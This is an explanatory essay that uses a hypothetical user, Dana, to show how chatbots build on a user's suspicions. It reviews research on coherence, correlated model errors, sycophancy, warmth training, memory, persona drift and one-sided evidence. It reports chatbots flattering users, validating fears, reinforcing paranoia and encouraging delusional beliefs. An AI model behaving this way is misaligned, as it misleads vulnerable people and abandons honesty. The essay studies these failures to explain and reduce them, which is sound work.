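### Details that improve a story and make it less likely

Dana and the chatbot also added to her story when her manager thanked her. They said the manager was keeping up appearances, which made the story more coherent because it now explained the thanks. In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that an addition like this can make a story more coherent without making it more likely to be true, because the claim that ties the others together must also be true.

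The standard illustration concerns an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These two claims fit together badly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and the three claims fit together well. Yet "a bird that cannot fly and is a penguin" cannot be more probable than "a bird that cannot fly", because every animal that fits the first description also fits the second.

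Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this compares the wrong probabilities. We also know that Jane, Carl and Rick made their reports, and we should take that into account. The comparison should be between

$$P(A_1, A_2, A_3 \mid E_1, E_2, E_3) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A_1, A_2 \mid E_1, E_2)$$

where $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the three claims and $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ the reports of them. Bovens and Olsson showed that the larger set can then be the more probable one.

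To see how, suppose that Tweety is one of 100 animals: 48 birds that fly, one penguin, one ostrich, and 50 flightless animals that are not birds. Before any reports, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2%, and the chance that Tweety is a penguin is 1%. If Jane's and Carl's reports each have a likelihood ratio of 4, they raise the chance of a flightless bird to 7.5%. People rarely call an animal a penguin by mistake, so Rick's report that Tweety is a penguin gets a ratio of 80. Together, the three reports raise the chance that all three claims are true to 76%.

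Bovens and Olsson's reply works only if Rick saw the animal. If he only heard what Jane and Carl had said, and suggested a penguin because it would explain both, he would have said so whatever Tweety was. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that all three claims are true is 3.8%. That is half the 7.5% for the two claims without his, although the three claims are just as coherent as they would be if he had seen the animal. When the chatbot helped Dana explain the thanks, it was in the same position as Rick when he had only heard the others. The reply therefore doesn't help her, and Klein and Warfield's point fully applies to her story.

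### What the impossibility theorems prove

Philosophers have tried to measure coherence, partly to find out when it is a sign of truth. Two of the simplest measures for a pair of claims are these:

$$C_1(A, B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)} \qquad C_2(A, B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A) \times P(B)}$$

$C_1$, from David Glass and Olsson, is the probability that both claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. $C_2$, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that both are true by what it would be if the claims were independent. Both measures extend to larger sets, and they can disagree. Among the 100 animals, adding "Tweety is a penguin" lowers $C_1$ from 0.02 to 0.01 but raises $C_2$ from 0.08 to 3.8. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) count this case against $C_1$, because the added claim plainly makes the set fit together better. They propose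 a measure that combines the two.

No measure of coherence is a dependable sign of truth. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. They assumed favorable conditions, with witnesses who are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. They also assumed that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say. Even then, every informative measure sometimes ranks the less probable of two sets of reports as more coherent. Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims where the witnesses' reliability determines which set is more probable, so whichever set a measure ranks higher is the less probable one at some level of reliability. Some defenders of coherence accept the theorems but argue that coherence can still be a useful rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence went with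 higher probability in most cases for almost every established measure. Hartmann and Trpin think that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing, but they too assume independent and partly reliable sources. Others reject the theorems' premises. Huemer denies that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say, because two witnesses who each assert something once provide more support than one witness who asserts it twice. Olsson accepts that a defender can hold more things equal when comparing sets, but warns that enough such conditions would make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

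Huemer's example carries over directly to chatbots. Ten agreements in one conversation are a single witness repeating itself.

### Asking a fresh chat or a second model

Dana could look for a second opinion by opening a new chat. If memory is switched off, the model can't build on its earlier replies. But it is still the same model, and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed fresh answers collected by 53 computer science students, 50 for each question. On hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so that error rate should not be read as current. Ding also found a weak positive correlation between consistency and correctness.

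Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula that converts $n$ sources with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the sources' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured such correlations for rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty fresh answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

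In that study, agreement from a different model was only slightly better evidence than agreement from a fresh chat. Larger models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models could easily exceed the random baseline without sharing flaws from training, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone, including people. But errors shared for that reason are just as misleading to someone counting votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84% of questions, while the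 best single model was right on 90.5%.

Hossain and colleagues had three recent models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two replies was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so by the formula the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. The formula estimates how much independent information they provide, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

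A second opinion from such a model still adds some evidence. Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time, and two options seem equally likely at first. One judge's verdict makes the odds 11.5 to 1 in favor of the option it picks. If the second judge agrees, the odds rise to about 132 to 1 if the judges' errors are independent, but only to about 19 to 1 if their errors correlate at 0.56.

Other results are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer in 530 math problems, and did so on only 6 of 198 hard science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole, a convention they shared, while the answer key gave it per gram. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted the questions that every model got wrong, whether or not the wrong answers matched.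 These were about 5% of one set of math problems and none of 130 science questions. Agreement among different models is therefore good evidence when a question has one correct answer that can be worked out from the question itself, though it is weaker evidence than a simple count suggests.

Dana's question is more open-ended than these. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that these scores overstate the similarity. Between 20 and 32% of replies that answered the same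 request with different ideas also scored above 0.8, and the original study had no human replies for comparison. Some excess similarity remained after this correction. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

If most models interpret Dana's week as the start of a dismissal, their agreement may likewise show only that this is the usual interpretation of such a week. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, so Dana might get less common interpretations by asking for them.

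Different models also receive the same account from Dana. The test questions in these studies contained the information needed to answer them, but her account leaves out her holiday, so even ten models with different training would all lack that fact. Pasting in the earlier conversation would make things worse, because the second model could adopt the first one's interpretation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the same point about software, where a second AI agent that writes tests for a program reduces shared errors only if it does not adopt the first agent's interpretation of the task. A second model that disagrees despite receiving the same input deserves attention. For example, Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe in a mathematical breakthrough while talking to ChatGPT, began to doubt it after he consulted another chatbot.

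## Why chatbots extend the story they are given

On the first evening, Dana asked whether she was reading too much into her week. The chatbot built on her suspicion when it could have said that she might be. Chatbots tend to do this for several reasons. One is the way language models produce text, which would have this effect even in a chatbot that never flattered anyone. Others are training, features such as memory, and the course of the conversation.

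### Building on the user's premises

A language model produces a likely continuation of its input, so once Dana has written that her manager has turned cold, a natural reply is about what a cold manager might be planning. Most of the time the model has to accept what users tell it. It can't check whether Dana has a meeting on Thursday, and a chatbot that doubted every such statement would be no help in planning her week. But it can easily treat an interpretation, such as "the request for files was a handover", the same way as a report of an event, such as "my manager asked for my files".

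A model can accept a premise without being sycophantic. It may build on a frightening story simply because the story is in the conversation, even if the user would much rather hear that it is false.

Details in the input can also influence a reply more than they should. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of how chatbots might contribute to delusions, gives an example of what researchers call semantic leakage. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". You can infer almost nothing about a man's job from his favorite color, but yellow and school buses often occur together in text. Similarly, when researchers asked for stories about a child, the child's name influenced what happened in them.

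The same review also cites work by Dubois and colleagues suggesting that models agree more when users state a belief with greater certainty and in the first person. Dana began with a question, but by the end of the week she was writing that she had always been the one who gets discarded. If the finding holds, her growing confidence would itself have made the chatbot more agreeable.

### Training on human preferences

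For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems. The models gave more positive feedback on the same text when users said in advance that they liked it than when users gave no opinion. The researchers also found that, in the human judgments used in training, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

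*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a case of proxy failure. Developers want replies that are accurate, relevant and good for people in the long run, but all of that is hard to score, so they use ratings as a proxy. People rate agreement highly because it feels good at the time.

A rater who saw only the chatbot's first reply to Dana would probably have liked it, because it was kind, took her seriously, and said reasonable things about early signs of dismissal. The harm came over several evenings of reasonable replies, so raters who judge single replies can easily miss it.

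### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it released on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering users. On this description, a chatbot can be sycophantic toward Dana by encouraging her fears, even if it says nothing nice about her.

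In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions, and to add more safeguards.

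The software developer Simon Willison criticized this first statement as thin, but welcomed the longer account that followed and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Willison (2025) noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then gone through five major updates since its launch. A user's experience of a chatbot in March may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond in May, even if its name has not changed.

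### Training for warmth

Companies also train models to sound friendly, and this can make them less accurate even when nobody rewards agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original.

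The test questions had definite answers and covered medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task, and the warm models did worse on all four kinds. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as that the user felt sad or believed a particular wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
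|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but these average effects are a better guide to its results. The sadness figure is striking because a remark about feeling down has no bearing on a medical question. Warm models were least likely to give an accurate answer to people who were upset, who may need one most.

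A warm model can make a falsehood seem plausible without endorsing it outright. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the hoax that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response", which leaves a worried reader thinking it might work.

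Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

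The proposed explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to avoid contradicting people. The experiment did not test this hypothesis separately from the effect.

Instructions alone can produce the effect, without special training. In the 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers instructed two of the original models to be warm. The results were weaker and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated wrong beliefs. A company that builds an app on someone else's model could cause the same problem with a few lines of instructions.

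These experiments used single questions that, unlike Dana's, have known answers. They make it plausible that a friendly chatbot would agree with her too readily, especially on the evening when she wrote about people who had dropped her, but they don't show how strong that tendency would be.

### Mirroring the user's language

People in conversation tend to pick up one another's words and sentence patterns, and chatbots do the same. Augustin and colleagues call this linguistic alignment and review several studies that measure it. In one, Blevins and colleagues had 16 language models continue existing dialogues. The models adapted to the other speaker in reply length, use of small grammatical words and repetition of names.

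Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,319 real English conversations with GPT-4o and found that the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved toward the model's style gradually. Another analysis of 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries found that chatbots adapted to people more than people adapted to them, though it used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

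A chatbot can mirror Dana's words without agreeing with her. For example, it can use her word "handover" while telling her that the request for files probably wasn't one. But mirroring can make agreement seem more significant than it is. If Dana introduces the word and the chatbot uses it in its next three replies, it may start to sound like an established description of what happened. She may also have picked up some of the chatbot's vocabulary, so by the end of the week each is choosing words under the other's influence.

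None of this shows that mirroring causes false beliefs. Augustin and colleagues point out that it is still unknown whether closer alignment makes delusions more likely.

### Personalization and memory

A chatbot also adapts the content of its replies to the person. Augustin and colleagues call this hyperpersonalized generation and distinguish it from mirroring because it concerns ideas and personal history, not wording. When the chatbot connected Dana's manager with the friend who drifted away, it produced an explanation that would fit almost no one else. A book on workplace politics would have offered only general remarks about managers.

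Personalized content can be persuasive even when its explanation is wrong, because it includes details the user knows are accurate. Dana remembers that the friend drifted away and that the employer cut her job, so she can confirm much of what the chatbot writes. These accurate details may make the whole explanation seem well supported, although Dana supplied them all herself.

Stored memory can carry an interpretation into conversations where nobody has argued for it. Suppose the software saves a note that Dana "has a pattern of being discarded". A month later, she opens a new chat because a friend has canceled dinner. The note is already in the model's input, where it looks much like saved facts such as her job title or city. The chatbot might then interpret the canceled dinner as part of the pattern before Dana has mentioned the pattern herself.

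Memory can also help. If Dana had earlier asked the same chatbot to plan her holiday, a saved note of the dates might have led it to suggest that her colleagues were arranging cover for her. Whether memory helps therefore depends largely on whether the stored notes record events separately from interpretations of them.

The direct evidence for an effect of personalization is thinner than for warmth. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, and Augustin and colleagues cite chat logs in which chatbots rephrased what users wrote, extended it, and told them that they were unique and their thoughts had grand implications. They argue that this goes beyond agreement, which seems right because agreement only adds confidence to a belief, whereas an extension gives the user a further belief that supports the first. But these observations don't isolate personalization as a cause.

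A friend would also get tired, and after hearing Dana out for an hour might change the subject or ask whether she has spoken to anyone at work. Jared Moore, who studies delusional conversations with chatbots, told Stanford HAI that models tend to extend conversations and defer to the user, and that they lack ways to slow down a conversation that is spiraling.

### How a model's character drifts

Developers train a chatbot to respond in the character of a helpful assistant. The model can also write as a pirate, a prophet or a ghost, because it learned from writing of all kinds. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated how firmly models stay in the assistant's character as a conversation goes on.

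The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They instructed each model to play 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts, hermits and bards at the other. The researchers then defined the assistant axis as the direction from the average role's activations to the default assistant's. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

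Next they simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature were among those most likely to cause drift.

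The data suggest that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, not on a gradual drift that built up with every turn. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it would move from the previous reply. Long emotional conversations may therefore drift largely because the user keeps sending emotional messages, in which case a practical question could bring the model back quickly.

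*The Dynamics of Delusion* found that the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest pathway in the chat logs it analyzed. This can be consistent with Lu and colleagues' findings, because they measured the model's character in short simulated conversations, while *The Dynamics of Delusion* followed delusional content through long conversations with real people. A chatbot could return to its usual professional manner and still build on a false claim from forty messages earlier.

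To find out whether drift causes bad replies, the researchers prevented it. They called their method activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $v$ for the direction of the assistant axis and $\tau$ for a minimum position along it. If the model's current position, $\langle h, v \rangle$, is below the minimum, the formula moves the activations back up to it, and otherwise it changes nothing. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The harmful replies came from prompts that told the model to play a dangerous character, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with false beliefs.

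A simulated conversation that Anthropic describes comes closer to Dana's situation. The user came to believe that they were awakening an AI's consciousness. Qwen was suitably cautious at first, but later encouraged the belief. When the researchers repeated the conversation with the same user messages and capped the activations, Qwen remained cautious. This is good evidence that drift contributed in that conversation, though one example can't show how often it does. A model can also leave the assistant's character harmlessly, such as when someone asks for a poem in a rough, ironic voice.

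### Two accounts of the feedback loop

So far each cause has appeared separately. In a real conversation they would act together, and two recent papers propose how.

Dohnány and colleagues call their account bidirectional belief amplification. A user expresses a belief, and the chatbot adapts to it and repeats it fluently and confidently. The user takes this as independent support, becomes surer, and states the belief more strongly in the next message, which the chatbot adapts to in turn. Human tendencies matter as much in this account as the chatbot's. People prefer information that fits what they already believe and readily attribute understanding to something that talks like a person. Psychosis may increase the risk, because people who have it tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

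To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. Each began much as Dana's did, with a user whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch and who suspected this was intentional. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user tended to precede more paranoid replies from the chatbot (regression coefficient 0.45), and more paranoid replies tended to precede more paranoid messages from the user (0.37). Both coefficients control for each party's earlier paranoia.

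The simulation shows that such a loop can occur, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to show varying degrees of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia. A chatbot's words may affect a copy of GPT-4o-mini very differently from how they affect Dana, who has a manager she can talk to and years of office experience. The paper calls many aspects of the proposal speculative and leaves open how common the loop is.

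The other account, the "amplification spiral" that Augustin and colleagues described in the journal *NPP—Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience* in June 2026, gives the chatbot a larger role. On this view, mirroring, personalized content and sycophancy combine, so that the chatbot repeats the user's language, expands the user's ideas and approves of the result. There is separate evidence for each of the three, but their joint effect on delusions is a hypothesis, and no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

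The spiral also does not explain why most heavy users never develop delusions. For that, the paper points to differences among people, such as isolation, lack of sleep, drug use and a family history of psychosis. It separates cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from cases in which new beliefs arise in a previously healthy person. For the second group, the better comparison may be how people come to accept a conspiracy theory or join a cult.

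Dohnány and colleagues say that in extreme cases the loop resembles *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share a delusion. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because *folie à deux* usually involves a dominant partner who passes on an existing delusion, and a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. Dana's case supports their caution, because the theory about her manager emerged from her exchange with the chatbot, which did not start with one.

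### How far current models still do this

Newer models have replaced nearly all the models in these experiments. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. The results show how warmth training or an emotional conversation can affect a language model, but the percentages don't measure rates in the chatbots of late 2026.

More recent evidence comes from actual use. Augustin and colleagues report that sycophancy persists in newer models, citing chat logs from 19 people who had delusional conversations, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. A January 2026 analysis led by Sharma covered a much broader sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Such conversations were considerably more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters,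 and the distortion arose mainly through sycophantic validation.

These figures are compatible because the first describes what chatbots did in conversations that had already gone wrong, and the second estimates how often conversations go badly wrong. Milder agreement of the kind Dana received would not count as severe, so it could be much more common than one in a thousand.

Developers can also change how sycophantic a model is. OpenAI reversed the sharp increase of April 2025 by returning to an earlier version of the model, and cold training lowered some models' error rates. But a model that agrees less is not necessarily a better guide. Ibrahim and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding wrong beliefs to questions, which is the right way to detect false agreement. However, a model that contradicted every user's stated belief could still do well on such a test, because all the stated beliefs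 in it are wrong.

Needless disagreement would be as uninformative to Dana as automatic agreement. Suppose a chatbot objects to 95% of users who are wrong and 90% of users who are right. Dana was 31% confident after her colleague's report, and an objection from this chatbot should lower her confidence only to about 30%. Its agreement, which is rarer, should raise her confidence to 47%, because it agrees with 10% of users who are right and 5% of those who are wrong. Developers therefore need to test models on matched pairs of users, one right and one wrong, and measure how well the replies distinguish between them.

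The tests should also continue past the first reply. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to reverse their positions too readily when a user challenges them. A chatbot might sensibly tell Dana that her colleagues could be arranging holiday cover, then drop the idea as soon as she says she knows her manager better than it does.

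## Why agreement makes even careful users confident

When the chatbot agreed with Dana after her colleague's report, her confidence should have risen from 31% to 32%. Experiments suggest that people respond to agreement much more strongly than that. Part of this comes from ordinary habits of mind, which affect attentive people with no stake in the matter. The rest comes from the way a chatbot selects evidence, which can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

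### Hearing one side of a case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, had 137 students read neutral accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after it had him arrested for trespassing because he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. The students then read the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's, both or neither, and predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides found for the plaintiff. The arguments added no new facts, and the researchers repeatedly reminded students who had read only one side that the jurors had seen more than they had.

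Despite the reminders, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, while those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes wide against 11.1), so they were more confident, although they should have been less confident because they knew less. Their predictions were no more accurate, and in some conditions were worse.

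Brenner and colleagues conclude that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. One lawyer's arguments fit together until the opposing lawyer's are added. When 203 other students watched actors deliver the arguments on video, the gap between the two groups that each heard only one side grew to about five votes.

Most students knew better in principle, since 60% of them said in a further experiment that they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. Before predicting, some students had to rate whether the missing arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This cut the gap between the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so the other students had probably failed to think about the other side rather than underestimated it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein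 and Fischhoff, 1980) had proposed a similar explanation for overconfidence, that people look for reasons to support the answer they have chosen and disregard reasons against it.

Dana's evenings with the chatbot resemble the one-sided conditions, because it added arguments but no facts about her manager, and nobody argued for the holiday story. Brenner and colleagues found the largest bias when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is roughly true of her two stories.

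### When the conclusion changes the evidence

On the first evening, Dana began to see the request for files as a handover rather than a nuisance. Psychologists have reproduced this kind of change in the laboratory. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) first had 334 people read short, unrelated stories. In one, a woman identified the man who had left flowers on a colleague's desk, and participants rated how likely she was to be right. Later they read about Tim O'Reilly, an employee accused of murdering a security guard. The case contained the same elements as the stories, including a technician who identified O'Reilly as the man hurrying out of an office. Participants gave a verdict and rated the evidence again.

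About 36% convicted him and the rest acquitted him. Those who convicted now rated the evidence as more incriminating than they had in the unrelated stories, and those who acquitted rated it as less incriminating. Even general beliefs, such as the belief that people usually identify someone correctly after seeing them once or twice, shifted toward their verdicts.

In a second study, 183 people predicted whether a couple would stay together. Their ratings of the facts shifted in the same way, though their general beliefs did not. The researchers told some of them that the task measured social intelligence, hoping to make them think harder, but the shift was just as large.

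Bayesian accounts of judgment let a conclusion influence how we assess the evidence, so Read and colleagues go too far when they say these accounts rule this out and count these results against them. If the rest of the evidence makes O'Reilly's guilt likely, a Bayesian will also think it more likely that the technician saw him. It would be a mistake to then count the improved identification as further evidence of guilt. Dana makes this mistake when she interprets the request for files as a handover because she believes her manager is pushing her out, and then cites the handover as evidence for that belief.

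The findings in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a follow-up by the same researchers, are harder to explain as good reasoning. In one of its five studies, they assigned people a verdict, and this alone strongly affected how those people evaluated the evidence, even though an assigned verdict is not evidence of anything. In another, people who changed their minds about the verdict changed their view of the facts to match. Simon also describes an earlier experiment with Keith Holyoak, in which information favoring one side shifted people's judgments on points that had little or nothing to do with it.

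These studies use Thagard's theory as a description of how people think. The mind settles on the interpretation that satisfies the most constraints, and adjusts its view of individual pieces of evidence along the way. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, stress that this process is normal and mostly useful, since it lets people reach a decision from many ambiguous cues. It produces bias when some of the inputs are wrong or have too much weight. An interpretation that a chatbot repeats every evening could easily gain too much weight.

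### Clarity as a reason to stop

An account that feels clear also seems to need little further checking. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. People need some such signal because nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly.

People can feel that they understand something when they don't. When people understand something, they can sort its parts into categories, see how they connect, produce new explanations and describe it to others. A system of ideas that makes all this easy will feel like understanding even if it is false. Such a system is also easier to design if it doesn't have to be accurate.

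Much of Nguyen's argument concerns people who exploit this weakness deliberately, but it also applies when no one does. A superb pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well, even though the baker means no harm. A chatbot could be similarly hostile for someone trying to find out what is going on at work. It is very good at categorizing, connecting and explaining, and is as fluent with a false story as with a true one. By the third evening Dana could explain any event at the office in a sentence, so she felt no confusion that might have prompted her to ask a colleague.

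Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that would explain several findings, but does not test it directly. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, makes the stronger claim that an experience of clarity can sometimes compel a person to believe something.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

None of this research studied chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their effect directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some used a version made about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and others used a non-sycophantic version. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the second, a difference of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise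 repair the relationship.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written conflict and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. These conflicts came from an internet forum whose users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so by that standard the added conviction was a mistake. The experiment with real conflicts had no such verdict, and it compared only the two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether one raised people's conviction or the other lowered it. Still, people's conviction depended on which chatbot they had talked to, which has no bearing on who was right.

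The researchers also varied the tone of the replies and what people believed about their source. A warm, human-sounding reply was no more convincing than a neutral one with the same message. This is compatible with the finding that training for warmth makes models less accurate, because that training changes the content of replies as well as their tone. It also made no difference whether people were told that a reply came from an AI or thought it came from a person, so a label reading "written by AI" would probably not protect anyone. The people most affected were those who regarded the adviser as objective.

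A finding in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint may help explain how this works. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's perspective. Its users therefore heard one side of a case, as Brenner's students did, but nobody reminded them of this.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The study also separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation, and found that the facts drove the change in attitudes while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.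 If that is right, removing the validation but not the one-sided facts would make a chatbot less pleasant but hardly less misleading.

People in these experiments also viewed the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Together with Cheng and colleagues' result about objectivity, this means that the chatbots most likely to mislead people are also the ones people are most likely to consider objective.

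### Guessing a rule about numbers

Political attitudes and personal conflicts rarely have an answer that researchers can look up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a puzzle with a known answer, based on one the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" typically tries 8-10-12, learns that it fits, and becomes more confident. Wason's rule was any increasing numbers, so sequences chosen to fit the guess could never expose the mistake.

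In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
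|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a random list fixed in advance | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

GPT-5.1, with no instruction to confirm people's guesses, had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm them. Another group, whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time.

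Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. These sequences did not depend on anything the participant had said, so they were outside evidence in the sense used here. Most of these participants still failed, but they were aware that they didn't know the rule. Sequences chosen to contradict the participant worked only about half as well as random ones, and not significantly better than confirming ones. When a chatbot contradicts the user on purpose, what it presents still depends on the user's opinion.

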